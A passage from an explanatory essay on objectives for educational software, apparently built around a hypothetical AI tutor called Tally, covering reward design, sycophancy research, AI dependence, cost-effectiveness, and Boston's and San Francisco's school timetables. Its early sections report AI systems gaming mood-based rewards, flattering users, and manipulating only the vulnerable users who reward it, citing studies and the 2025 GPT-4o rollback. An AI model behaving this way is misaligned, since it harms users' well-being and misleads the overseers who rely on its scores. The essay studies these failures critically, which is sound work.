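Rewarding the change in mood during a session would give Tally no credit for students who arrive happy, but Tally would then gain when students arrive unhappy. Suppose Leo's mood score used to be 7 at both the start and end of his lesson, which earns nothing. If a warning about his streak makes him anxious all evening, he starts at 5 and returns to 7 when he is relieved that the streak is safe. Tally earns 2 points, even though the warning made Leo's day worse.

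A tutor can also discourage honest answers. Designers might reasonably have Tally ask five follow-up questions whenever a student gives a score below 4, in case she needs help. Students who want to get to lunch will soon learn to answer 4. If Tally is a chatbot that writes its own questions, training favours whichever wording comes before higher scores. Without anyone intending it, Tally may start saying "I really hope I helped today!" because this brings higher scores than a neutral question, particularly from a polite eight-year-old who thinks the tutor will be hurt. Fixed wording would help, as would sending requests for help to a counsellor through a channel separate from the score.

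Engineers can take the timing and wording of a question out of Tally's control, but they can't remove Tally's influence on the student's mood, because the reward was meant to make Tally improve it. So they have to compare the score with things it leaves out, such as unaided tests, sleep and what students say months later.

### Flattery

Language models provide the best evidence on this problem because companies train them partly on people's approval. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief above a correct one. A maths tutor trained this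 way might learn to call Amira's answer of 2/5 creative instead of telling her it was wrong.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April. In May the company said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

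OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update included several changes, so the case doesn't prove that the buttons alone were responsible. OpenAI also pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, which is a good reason to keep collecting them.

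The update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update. The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it could not have caught the problem. A company that trained Tally on students' moods and then used a mood survey to approve the release would make the same mistake.

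Averages can also hide flattery aimed at a few people. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Some of the models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation and to behave well with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The users' weaknesses were artificial too, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But if 2% of Tally's students rewarded the tutor for telling them to skip their homework, a school-wide survey would probably miss it.

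*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some people received flattering responses about a personal conflict and others received more critical ones. Those who were flattered became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

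These were short experiments with adults, and they measured what people intended to do. They still matter for a student well-being score because the flattering model would have scored higher on satisfaction and likely return visits while making people's relationships slightly worse. If a tutor tells a student she was right to stop speaking to her best friend, no exam will reveal the mistake, as one eventually would if the tutor had praised her wrong answers about fractions.

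A tutor can be warm and still correct mistakes. Tally can tell Amira that finding a common denominator was a good idea and that her next step was wrong. To check that a student's tone doesn't affect the tutor's verdict, a designer could give it identical work from a student who sounds confident and one who sounds unsure, and compare the verdicts.

### Dependence

A student who relies on an AI tutor may feel better whenever she uses it and rate it highly, while the rest of her life stays the same or gets worse. This is hard to detect with a questionnaire based on self-determination theory, because a chatbot that feels like a friend could raise her score for relatedness without bringing her closer to another person.

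In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The effect appeared day after day over a week, but a week is too short to show whether people saw less of their friends as a result.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial in which they asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less.

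The last finding is the most cited and the weakest. The researchers assigned which kind of chatbot people used but not how much they used it, so lonely people may have talked to it for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier.

Later trials by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025), with more than 3,500 people, varied how strongly a model behaved as though it wanted a relationship with the user. Over a month, people enjoyed talking to the relationship-seeking models less and less, but became more attached to them and more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Using the models had no detectable benefit for their social or psychological health. Users found a moderate amount of relationship-seeking behaviour most appealing, so a company that adjusted its chatbot to please them would tend to settle near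 the level that also produced the most attachment.

This comes close to Parfit's imagined drug, which gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for more. Return visits would rise with attachment, and a company could easily take this as a sign that the chatbot was helping. The participants were adults using chatbots for conversation, so the results may not apply to a twelve-year-old who practises fractions for half an hour a week. The results are more relevant to a homework tutor that remembers a student's worries and asks about her day.

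Attachment also makes a mistake harder to undo. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about losing the old model that the company quickly brought it back for paying customers. Some found it more useful, and others described losing a friend. A school that removes a popular tutor could face the same complaints whether or not the tutor was good for students.

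To look for dependence, Tally's makers could replace the tutor with ordinary exercises for a month in some randomly selected, willing classes. They would ask students several times about their sleep, friends and mood, and compare their answers with those from classes that kept the tutor. If students without Tally felt worse for a few days and then recovered, they had probably got used to it without needing it. If they still felt worse after a month, Tally may have been doing them some good, or the dependence may take longer than a month to fade. A test without the tutor would help the company decide which was more likely.

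## Cost and cost-effectiveness as objectives

A tutoring system that benefits students still costs money, and a district that pays for it has less to spend on teachers, counsellors and buses. People call a purchase "efficient" for at least three reasons, which can lead to different choices.

Suppose a district has up to $80,000 to help 1,000 students who are behind in maths, and it can choose one of three offers. The figures in this example are invented.

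| Offer | Total cost | Total gain, in test points | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed worksheets | $2,000 | 100 | $20 |
| Tally | $20,000 | 2,000 | $10 |
| Human tutors for 200 of the students | $80,000 | 2,400 | $33 |

If the district wants to spend as little as possible and will accept any gain at all, it buys worksheets. If it ranks the offers by cost-effectiveness, the amount of a chosen outcome per unit of money, it buys Tally. If it wants the most points its budget can buy, it hires the tutors. With *C*(*x*) as the cost of an offer and *O*(*x*) as its outcome, the three objectives are

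$$\min_x C(x)\ \text{ subject to }\ O(x)\ge b$$

$$\max_x \frac{O(x)}{C(x)}$$

$$\max_x O(x)\ \text{ subject to }\ C(x)\le B$$

Here *b* is the smallest outcome the district will accept and *B* is its budget. Minimising cost is a bad objective only to the extent that *b* is low. With a minimum of 1,500 points, the cheapest acceptable offer would be Tally, and with a minimum of 2,200 points it would be the tutors.

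All three objectives give zero weight to anything missing from *O*. If Tally made 100 of the students dread maths, every figure in the table would stay the same. The objectives also leave out any cost missing from *C*, which usually covers only what the district itself pays, so an hour that a parent spends sorting out a forgotten password isn't counted.

### Learning-adjusted years of schooling

Economists who compare education programmes across countries need an outcome that fits them all. A scholarship may keep children in school for longer, while a teaching programme helps them learn more in the same time. In 2018 the World Bank began publishing figures in learning-adjusted years of schooling, which combine the two. For a whole country, the calculation multiplies the years a child can expect to spend in school by students' average test score as a share of a high benchmark. If children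 expect ten years of school and average 400 points against a benchmark of 625, they get

$$10\times\frac{400}{625}=6.4$$

learning-adjusted years. The other 3.6 years are time in school without the learning that the best systems would have provided.

Noam Angrist and colleagues (2020) applied learning-adjusted years to 150 evaluations of education programmes in 46 countries. They divided each test-score gain by the amount students learn in a year in a high-performing system. If that amount is 0.8 standard deviations, a programme that raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations adds a quarter of a learning-adjusted year. If the programme costs $50 per child, it adds half a year per $100. They found that some of the best programmes added the equivalent of three years of high-quality schooling per $100, while whole categories of other programmes added nothing.

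Differences that large matter a great deal to a poor country, and the unit is a much better measure than days of attendance. But it includes only time in school and test scores. A programme that stopped teachers from hitting children, without changing attendance or marks, would add zero learning-adjusted years, so a ministry that funded programmes strictly by this ranking would never fund it.

### Boston's buses and teenagers' sleep

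Boston's school district was spending over a tenth of its $1 billion budget on transport, more per student than any other US district. In *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019), Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin describe the computer program they designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to balance transport costs against students' health. The district abandoned the resulting timetable.

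Like many districts, Boston staggered its school day to reuse buses. Suppose three schools need ten buses each. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses can serve all three, but if they all start at 8:30, the district needs 30. Boston later saved almost $5 million a year by removing 50 buses, or about $100,000 per bus, so the 20 extra buses would cost around $2 million a year. Some schools therefore have to start early, and in Boston these were mostly high schools. About 74% of high school students started before 8:00.

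That is a bad time for teenagers. The body clock shifts later during puberty, which makes it hard for them to fall asleep early enough. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that they start school no earlier than 8:30, but a federal study found that only 17.7% of US high schools started that late in the 2011–12 school year. Researchers have linked early starts to lower achievement, depression, obesity and car accidents. Many of those links are correlations, but Carrell, Maghakian and West (2011) found stronger evidence at the US Air Force Academy, which assigned first-year students to courses at random and changed its timetable twice. Starting the day 50 minutes later improved achievement by about as much as having a teacher one standard deviation better.

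The MIT team began with the bus routes. Their program produced several sets of routes for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides, then chose one set per school so that buses could move easily from one school to the next. In their tests, choosing jointly from two sets per school gave results 20% better than choosing the best set for each school on its own.

The program found a way to serve Boston with 530 buses instead of 650. The district cautiously removed 50 in the autumn of 2017, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. This part of the project worked without changing any school's hours.

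The start times were harder. Even with only three possible times, 125 schools can be arranged in more ways than a 59-digit number can count. The program looked for the time *t* for each school *S* that minimised

$$\sum_{S} c_{S,t_S}+\sum_{S,S'} c_{S,t_S,S',t_{S'}}$$

The first sum adds up penalties for individual schools' start times, such as a high school starting before 8:00. The second adds up penalties for pairs of schools, mainly for how poorly their bus trips fit together. The program took a few schools at a time, found their best start times while keeping the others fixed, and repeated this until nothing improved.

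The district had consulted residents since 2016 and settled on four aims: later high school starts, fewer elementary students finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs students, and savings on transport that could be spent in classrooms. It wanted to achieve all four fairly. Each aim had a weight, as in the weighted sums for Tally, and the researchers explored tens of thousands of combinations.

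They also tried to optimise for what families and staff said they wanted, but found that raising average satisfaction by one point could require dozens of extra buses. People disagreed even within a single school. Response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, so a program that maximised survey satisfaction would have given those families less weight.

The chosen timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 p.m. from 33% to 15%. In theory, teenagers would sleep more and more young children would get home before dark. The district also expected to free as much as $18 million for classrooms.

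### Why Boston dropped the new times

If high schools start later, other schools have to start earlier or the district needs more buses. Boston officials said they had to move elementary schools earlier to control transport costs (GBH, *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times*, 2017). Their plan would have changed start times at 105 of the 125 schools, with some elementary schools starting at 7:15 (WBUR, 2017). Nearly half of all elementary students would have started at 7:30 or earlier, according to the Boston Teachers Union.

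For many families, school would have started two hours earlier. Parents asked how they could keep their jobs if school ended in the early afternoon, and who would pay for the extra childcare. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups said the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools Will Not Implement New School Start Times*. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic students. But parents at one such school, the Henderson, told WBUR that it would open much earlier and they couldn't see why (*BPS Reschedules Start Times Parents Push Back*, 2017).

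The Boston School Committee approved the new start times on 6 December 2017, but Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew them on 22 December after two weeks of protests. Two published accounts therefore seem to conflict but are both true. Bertsimas and colleagues write in their abstract that their method led the committee to unanimously approve the first reform of start times in thirty years. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported in 2019 that the district never put the new times into effect.

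The accounts also differ on what the committee approved. WBZ NewsRadio's *Boston Public Schools Not Changing School Times* (2017) reports that it approved new start and end times, while Bertsimas and colleagues write that it approved a policy that future timetables should optimise the agreed criteria. They later call the plan delayed. Because no student followed the new timetable, the 6% of high school students starting early and the $18 million for classrooms are only forecasts, whereas rerouting did save $5 million.

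The district's four aims went beyond saving money, and the program's plan would have improved teenagers' sleep. But none of the aims accounted for how much a family's schedule changed, or for a seven-year-old having to be at school by 7:15. If 5,000 families had each paid $20 a day for extra childcare over 180 school days, the total would have been $18 million, as much as the district hoped to save. Shifting this cost to families would have appeared in the district's accounts only as a saving.

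Engineers could have included these burdens in the program by adding a penalty to $c_{S,t}$ that grows with the change from a school's current start time, or by forbidding any move of more than 45 minutes. Bertsimas and colleagues also say that families' objections can become new objectives. But engineers can write an objection into a formula only after someone raises it, and many parents didn't learn how the plan would affect them until they saw their own school's new time.

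Keeping the old timetable also harmed people, but they were less visible in the protests. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods started later (the correlation between household income and start time was 0.78), and disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. When Chang withdrew the plan, he said the existing times still contained "institutional inequities". Parents who stood to lose a convenient schedule had an obvious reason to come to a meeting, but a fifteen-year-old probably didn't know that the plan might have let him sleep 40 minutes longer.

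### Comparing timetables in San Francisco

Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked with Zhen Lian on school start times in San Francisco. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, published in Management Science, describes the project, and UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, has published a summary for general readers. A California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00 by the autumn of 2022. San Francisco's 133 public schools used as many as 18 different start times, and some broke the new rule.

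The researchers used a rougher estimate of bus costs than in Boston, so their program could produce a timetable in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes. They narrowed the options to a few thousand affordable timetables and put them in an online spreadsheet. Officials could tick a box to add a requirement, see which timetables remained, and change their minds without waiting for the researchers.

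This helps when people don't know exactly what they want until they see what it costs. An official might ask for neighbouring elementary schools to finish at the same time, so that their teachers could train together, and find out within a minute whether that would require more buses. The researchers conclude that for problems like this, improving interactive tools is a better investment than speeding up algorithms.

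By April 2021 the district had chosen its timetable, with schools starting at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and it saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. A survey a year after the change suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved. Young children still got the earliest slot, because the law ruled out 7:50 for older students, but 7:50 is much easier on a family than 7:15.

San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. The law ruled out keeping the old times, and students were learning from home during the pandemic, so families had already lost their routines. The project therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to the spreadsheet. It's unclear how many people outside the district office used it. UVA Darden describes a tool for policymakers, while *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), which uses the case to study AI agents that help people make decisions,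 lists parents and principals among the users. The reported results cover money and approval, but not how much longer teenagers slept.

### Cheaper tutors

Software companies often present AI tutoring as a way to give every student a tutor at a price schools can afford. Chris Agnew, who directs an AI research centre at Stanford, told Education Week that he expects some schools to consider it for that reason while their funding is uncertain (Langreo, 2026, *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*). In August 2026 his centre and a sister organisation published a review of the evidence, *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (National Student Support Accelerator, 2026), which separates four tutoring models by how much contact a student has with a person.

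| Model | What the student gets | Evidence, as the review rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | A person teaches, in person or online | Robust, and highly effective |
| Human tutor with AI support | A person teaches, and AI helps that person behind the scenes | Early, but possibly as good as or better than a human alone |
| AI tutor with human support | AI teaches, and a person supervises | Early, and results depend on how schools run it |
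| AI tutor alone | AI teaches without a person overseeing it | Early, with unknown effectiveness |

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies that a human tutor can edit or ignore. Among the 1,000 elementary school students in the trial, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The difference was nine points for students of lower-rated tutors. The tool makes each hour of human tutoring more effective, but the district still has to pay for the tutor's time.

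The third model may be better than the review's cautious rating suggests. The SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* summarise an exploratory British trial in which human tutors supervised messages from LearnLM, a Google model. Students then succeeded on 66% of later, harder topics, compared with 61% after help from human tutors alone. But human helpers did not raise achievement in the reading-tutor trial described earlier.

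The National Student Support Accelerator sets standards for tutoring programmes and awards badges to providers, so it has some stake in human tutoring. But it has good reason to doubt the fourth model. In one study of 181,000 students who had access to a maths program, only 5% used it for the recommended 30 minutes a week, and 41% never logged on.

Non-use can reverse a ranking by cost-effectiveness. The review contains no prices, so suppose human tutoring costs $1,500 per student and raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations. Software costs $30 per student and raises scores by 0.1, but only for students who use it as recommended. If every student did, the gain per $100 would be about 0.33 for software and 0.02 for tutoring. If only 5% of students do, the software's average gain is 0.005, or about 0.017 per $100, which is slightly less than tutoring's.

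| | Cost per student | Average gain | Cost per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring | $1,500 | 0.3 | $5,000 |
| Software, 5% use it as recommended | $30 | 0.005 | $6,000 |
| Software, 10% use it as recommended | $30 | 0.01 | $3,000 |

At 5%, the software looks cheap but is less cost-effective than a human tutor. At 10%, it is more cost-effective by this measure, but the average student still gains only a thirtieth as much as with a human tutor, and a district can't close that gap by buying more licences for each student.

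A ranking by test scores would also leave out tutors' other effects. Students in Washington, D.C. were 7% less likely to be absent on days when they had tutoring, and the review attributes part of tutoring's success to students having someone they want to turn up for. Matthew Kraft, whose research with Blazar measured children's happiness in class, agrees that lasting relationships can help but told Education Week that personalised learning can succeed without them. He finds the evidence on more structured practice software promising when schools organise its use well. If he is right, it might make sense for a district to buy software for routine practice and spend its tutoring money on the students who most need a human tutor.

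### A price for well-being

One way to stop well-being from counting as zero is to give it a price. The British government uses a unit called the WELLBY, short for well-being-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, lasting one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) recommends valuing it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At 2024 prices the figure is £15,920, according to Bahl (2025), in *How do you measure a child's wellbeing?*

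Suppose a maths program lowers students' life satisfaction by 0.02 points for a year. In 2019 prices, the loss per student is

$$0.02\times £13{,}000=£260$$

The loss is £200 to £320 per student per year, or half that if the effect lasts only six months. At the midpoint of the full-year range, the loss for a school of 1,000 students is £260,000 a year, far more than most schools would expect to pay for a maths program. A company would have to show large learning benefits to justify it.

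The calculation can also start from the price and find the size of effect that would match it. The Treasury calls this switching-point analysis and recommends it when officials can't put a reliable figure on an effect. If a licence costs £40 per student, a fall of about 0.003 points over a year would do £40 of harm. A school that compares two programs by price alone therefore assumes that their effects on students' lives differ by less than that, which it has no way of knowing.

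The £260 figure is less precise than it looks. The Treasury warns against relying on estimated changes in life satisfaction from minor events such as extra trips to the cinema, and says there is almost no confidence in very small trials of trivial interventions. A fall of 0.02 points is tiny. By comparison, a study for the water company Anglian Water estimated that sewage flooding inside a home lowered life satisfaction by about 0.5 points. By the formula used earlier for Tally's trial, a company would need about 157,000 students on each version to detect a fall of 0.02 reliably.

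The price also depends on the method. For that sewage flood, the WELLBY approach gives a loss of £145,220 per home, but when researchers asked people to value a lower risk of flooding, their answers implied £101,500. For flooding outside the home, the WELLBY figure was more than twice the survey figure. The Treasury suggests that people who have lived through a flood may answer differently from people who imagine one. Students who have used an educational program for a year could likewise value it just as differently from parents who have read its brochure.

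The standard question about life satisfaction isn't suitable for children under ten. Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, finds that children generally give stable and valid answers from that age, and recommends using the ordinary WELLBY for them at the full adult value. For younger children he proposes a C-WELLBY. Researchers would measure something a small child or an adult can report, such as happiness or behaviour, and convert it into an equivalent change in life satisfaction. Parkes acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to value children's well-being. Amira, at twelve, is old enough for the standard question. But a company can't multiply Tally's daily mood ratings by £13,000, because the Treasury has no recommended way to price momentary feelings.

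I find it more troubling that the method adds up effects across students. If 100 students each lose 0.02 points, the total loss is two points, or £26,000. The total is the same if 99 students are unaffected and one loses two points, which could turn a fairly contented child into a very unhappy one. Most people would think the second case much worse. A school would still need limits that protect each student, as it would with a floor on average mood.

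Putting a price on harm can also allow a program that a limit on harm would rule out. If a program's effect on exam results were worth £500 per student, the program would pass the analysis despite the £260 loss. That may be the right decision when the loss is mild and temporary, like Sam's nerves about speaking French, and students gain something they value. But approval shouldn't be automatic, partly because the students whose results improve may not be the ones who are harmed.

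Ranking programmes by cost per WELLBY would avoid the argument over whether a WELLBY is worth £13,000, since the ranking is the same whatever value is used. In the Treasury's view, this works only when well-being captures everything a programme affects, as it might with a counselling service. For a maths tutor, it would count learning only to the extent that it raised students' life satisfaction during the period measured.

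Despite these problems, the WELLBY is useful for a rough first comparison, because leaving well-being out of a budget amounts to valuing it at zero, which is certainly too low.

### What the savings can buy

The same reasoning gives schools a good reason to care about cost. A counsellor who costs £50,000 a year needs to produce just under four WELLBYs to be worth her salary, which she could do by raising eight students' life satisfaction by half a point for a year. A school that wastes £50,000 on unused licences may therefore be giving up more well-being than the software could take away from its students.

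The Children's Commissioner for England warned in the *Children's Commissioner's Budget Briefing* (2018) that places in special schools and similar settings, which cost at least £10,000 each, were leaving local authorities with less money for school counselling and educational psychologists.

Boston's bus routing had a better outcome. The district redirected the $5 million a year to other priorities, according to K-12 Dive. Officials also learned from the program that younger children could have much shorter walks to their bus stops at little extra cost, so they didn't have to decide how much money shorter walks were worth. Boston had expected students of any age to walk up to half a mile, and it changed the rule so that most now walk no more than a fifth of a mile.

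## Why vendors and schools choose usage and cost

A school can see a program's price on an invoice and its minutes of use on a dashboard. To find out whether students are better off, it would need a survey, a comparison group and probably a year. Vendors and schools may care about students' well-being and still neglect it, because nobody measures it or rewards them for improving it.

### Rewarding one task out of two

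The standard economic model of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A principal, such as a school district, pays an agent, such as Tally's makers, for a job with several parts. Suppose there are two: keeping students practising, which the district can measure, and looking after their well-being, which it can't. The company puts effort $t_m$ into the measured task and $t_u$ into the unmeasured one. Its cost depends only on the total, because an hour of an engineer's time costs the same whichever task it goes to. If the district pays a fixed fee β plus a rate α for each unit of the measured task, the company is left on average with

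$$\beta+\alpha\,t_m-C(t_m+t_u)$$

The model assumes that people do some work willingly. In an invented example, the company supplies ten units of effort without a bonus. Beyond ten, each unit costs the company more than the last, with a marginal cost of *T* − 10 at a total of *T* units. With a fixed fee, it supplies the ten units and doesn't mind how it divides them, so the district can ask for five of each kind.

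Now the district adds a bonus of 2 for each unit of effort the company puts into practice time. The company works until another unit would cost it more than 2, which happens at 12 units. Total effort rises by 20%, but all of it goes into practice time, because moving a unit there from well-being costs the company nothing and earns it 2.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured effort, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed fee and no bonus at all. Their example is a home builder whose courtesy and attention to detail are harder to measure than finishing on time. A maths program that ignores well-being can still teach fractions, so "worthless" is too strong for Tally. When the two tasks aren't perfect substitutes and both receive some effort, the best rate is

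$$\alpha=\frac{B_m-B_u\,C_{mu}/C_{uu}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{mm}-C_{mu}^2/C_{uu}\right)}$$

*B* is the value to the district of one more unit of each task. $C_{mu}$ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of more effort on the other, while $C_{mm}$ and $C_{uu}$ are how fast each task's own cost rises. *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure. If the usage log is perfectly accurate, σ² is zero and the denominator equals 1. Suppose another unit of practice is worth 3 to the district and another unit of well-being is worth 4.

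| How the tasks interact | $C_{mu}/C_{uu}$ | Best rate for practice time |
|---|---|---|
| They compete for effort | 0.5 | 1 |
| They don't affect each other | 0 | 3 |
| Work on one makes the other cheaper | −0.5 | 5 |

Even with a perfect log, the district shouldn't pay the full value of practice when the tasks compete. At a ratio of 0.8, the best rate is slightly below zero, so the district should charge the company for minutes. The last row is also realistic, because engineers who learn why students give up on a problem can use that knowledge both to keep them practising and to spare them distress.

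The same reasoning applies to a school that the state judges by test scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom open with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop promoting curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Most teachers care about these things, which reduces the risk. Suppose a teacher gets satisfaction worth 5 from the first hour a week she spends with unhappy students, 4 from the second, then 3, 2 and 1. If she were offered a bonus of 2.5 for each hour of test practice, she would switch the last two hours to test practice and keep the first three. The simplest version of the model assumes that the agent has no favourite task, but adding such a preference explains why a modest bonus may do little damage in a school with committed staff.

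A company's reputation can have a similar effect. In the model, agents who own a lasting asset look after it, so the principal can safely offer them stronger incentives for output. Tally's makers own their brand and would lose sales if stories of miserable students spread, but that protects students only from harm that buyers hear about.

The model also has remedies besides a flat fee. The principal can forbid some activities, since a limit can substitute for an incentive when performance is hard to measure. The principal can also give the measurable tasks to one agent, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. For example, a district could pay a company by usage for drill and employ a counsellor on a salary. This works only to the extent that the tasks can be separated, and a tutor that tells Amira she is wrong is teaching her and affecting her mood at the same time.

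This argument is theoretical, and the evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite for it comes from outside education. In electronics, for instance, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of independent agents. That finding fits the model but doesn't show that it holds in schools.

### Licences and renewals

Software companies commonly sell schools a one-year licence for each student. The company's income that year doesn't depend on whether anyone logs in, but usage pays when the contract comes up for renewal. Instructure, which sells software for tracking what schools use, describes a large urban district where 80 campuses had bought the same maths and English product. The district wanted to know whether the campuses were using it "to fidelity", meaning as intended, because that would justify a larger contract for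 the whole district.

Suppose Tally costs $40 a student in a district of 10,000 students, or $400,000 a year. If a better usage report raises the chance of renewal from 70% to 80%, it is worth $40,000 in expected revenue. A change that stops 200 students dreading maths adds nothing to that revenue if the report stays the same. The company therefore has a financial incentive to increase the minutes students spend on Tally, even though the contract includes no bonus for them.

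Usage data is also available in time for purchasing decisions. K-12 Dive reported some years ago that most test results arrive too late for districts' annual purchasing deadlines, and that a successful pilot did not make a purchase more likely. Shorter contracts may make this worse. In a late 2025 survey of 229 district and school leaders, reported in EdWeek Market Brief's *School District Purchasing Priorities* (2026), 11% said new contracts could last one year at most, while 49% had no general limit. A one-year contract lets a district drop a bad program quickly, but the district must decide whether to renew using whatever evidence exists by spring. According to Tech & Learning's *What Works, What Doesn't, and How to Tell*, companies often supply usage dashboards, testimonials and charts matching the product to state standards, which may not show whether it works.

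Investors also watch usage because they are paying for future sales, and growth in active users is an early sign of those sales. This is one reason Duolingo reports its number of daily users to shareholders. The sums are large: *Logged In, Tuned Out* (Coffey, 2026) reports that two school software companies recently sold for $5.6 billion and $4.8 billion, and that IXL, which makes practice software, has annual revenue of $1.1 billion. Google can wait longer for sales. Coffey writes that it designed its school products to create a "pipeline of future users".

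Companies also favor usage because product tests can measure it quickly. Suppose Tally's makers want to know whether a new reminder raises the share of students who do a lesson that day from 40% to 41%. By the formula used earlier for life satisfaction, they need about 38,000 students on each version, and if they have that many, they will know the next morning. The life-satisfaction trial needed only 6,280 students on each version, but if the effect takes a year to appear, the company has to wait a year for the result.

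In that year it could run 50 week-long tests of clicks. If half of them find an improvement of 0.5%, about what Duolingo's reminder algorithm achieved in daily users, and the gains multiply, usage rises by

$$1.005^{25}-1\approx 13\%$$

The company can and should run the long trial alongside the short ones, but 25 small changes will have reached students before anyone knows how the first one affected their lives.

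### Evidence from the students who practise most

Vendors do publish studies of learning, but many of these studies report results only for students who used the program as much as the vendor recommends. Laurence Holt, an education researcher and adviser, collected several in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024):

| Program | Year of study | Gain among recommended users, in standard deviations |
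|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 2022 | 0.26 |
| i-Ready | 2019 | 0.22 |
| DreamBox | 2016 | 0.20 |
| IXL | 2023 | 0.14 |

The Khan Academy study covered 99 districts, and only 4.7% of students reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. Holt says the share was similarly low for the other products but gives no figures. Even if Khan Academy caused the whole gain of 0.26 among the students who reached that time, and other students gained nothing, the average across all students would be about 0.012. That is much less than the 0.084 in the second year of the Tennessee trial, which gave students a fixed time to practise.

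The program may not have caused the whole gain, either. Suppose ten of a school's 100 students are keen on maths and gain 12 points in a year whatever materials they have, while the other 90 gain 6. The school buys a program that teaches students nothing, and only the keen students use it as recommended. The vendor can then truthfully report that students who used the program as recommended gained twice as much as everyone else. Comparing students with the same earlier marks would remove only some of this bias, because two students with equal marks can differ in how much they want to improve or how much help they get at home.

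The selection may also happen between classrooms. The DreamBox study found that differences in use had more to do with teachers and schools than with students' preferences, so heavy users may have had organised teachers. A 2022 study in Washington, D.C., of another program, Zearn, found that the heaviest users were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas. The Khan Academy study found no such pattern.

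The share of students who use a program as recommended can be well above five per cent. Holly Korbey's *The Practice Problem* (Education Next, 2025) reports figures from Curriculum Associates, whose i-Ready program has 14 million students. About 60% of students in the early grades and around 40% in middle school met the recommended practice time. These are the company's own figures, and its internal study looked at students who practised for 30 to 49 minutes a week in 18 weeks of a 36-week year, which is a less strict standard than practising every week. The company recommends using i-Ready in lessons, and nearly 40% of its staff work in schools and classrooms. Use is probably higher where schools schedule time for the program.

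Students can reach the dose because they are struggling. Korbey describes a brother and sister in Minnesota who did their maths homework on IXL, which set more problems after wrong answers. An assignment could take a student who was good at it 20 minutes and one who struggled three hours, so a report on minutes would have ranked the brother, who has dyslexia, well above his sister. He rushed and guessed, so IXL gave him more problems. After many tearful nights, his mother began working through them with him on paper.

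Better evidence doesn't reliably win customers. ASSISTments is a homework platform where teachers choose the problems. In a three-year randomised trial across two states, its students scored significantly higher in maths than the control group, and still did so in later years. Korbey reports that it serves about 100,000 students, less than 1% of i-Ready's total. It is free, but it relied on word of mouth until about two years before her article, and its design was less polished than its commercial rivals'.

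### What buyers can check

Districts choose among these products with little money to spare. Tyton Partners (2026), a consultancy, found that 34% of superintendents had an operating deficit and 34% expected a smaller budget the following year. In Tech & Learning's *The State of School Purchasing Report (2026)*, a survey of 2,277 school and district decision-makers, 63% called subscription costs a deal-breaker. The other leading deal-breakers were a poor match with state standards (47%), complexity (41%) and trouble connecting to existing systems (37%). The publisher surveyed its own readers and wrote the report for marketers, so the results may not describe the average district. Still, a vendor reading the report would learn to compete on price and convenience.

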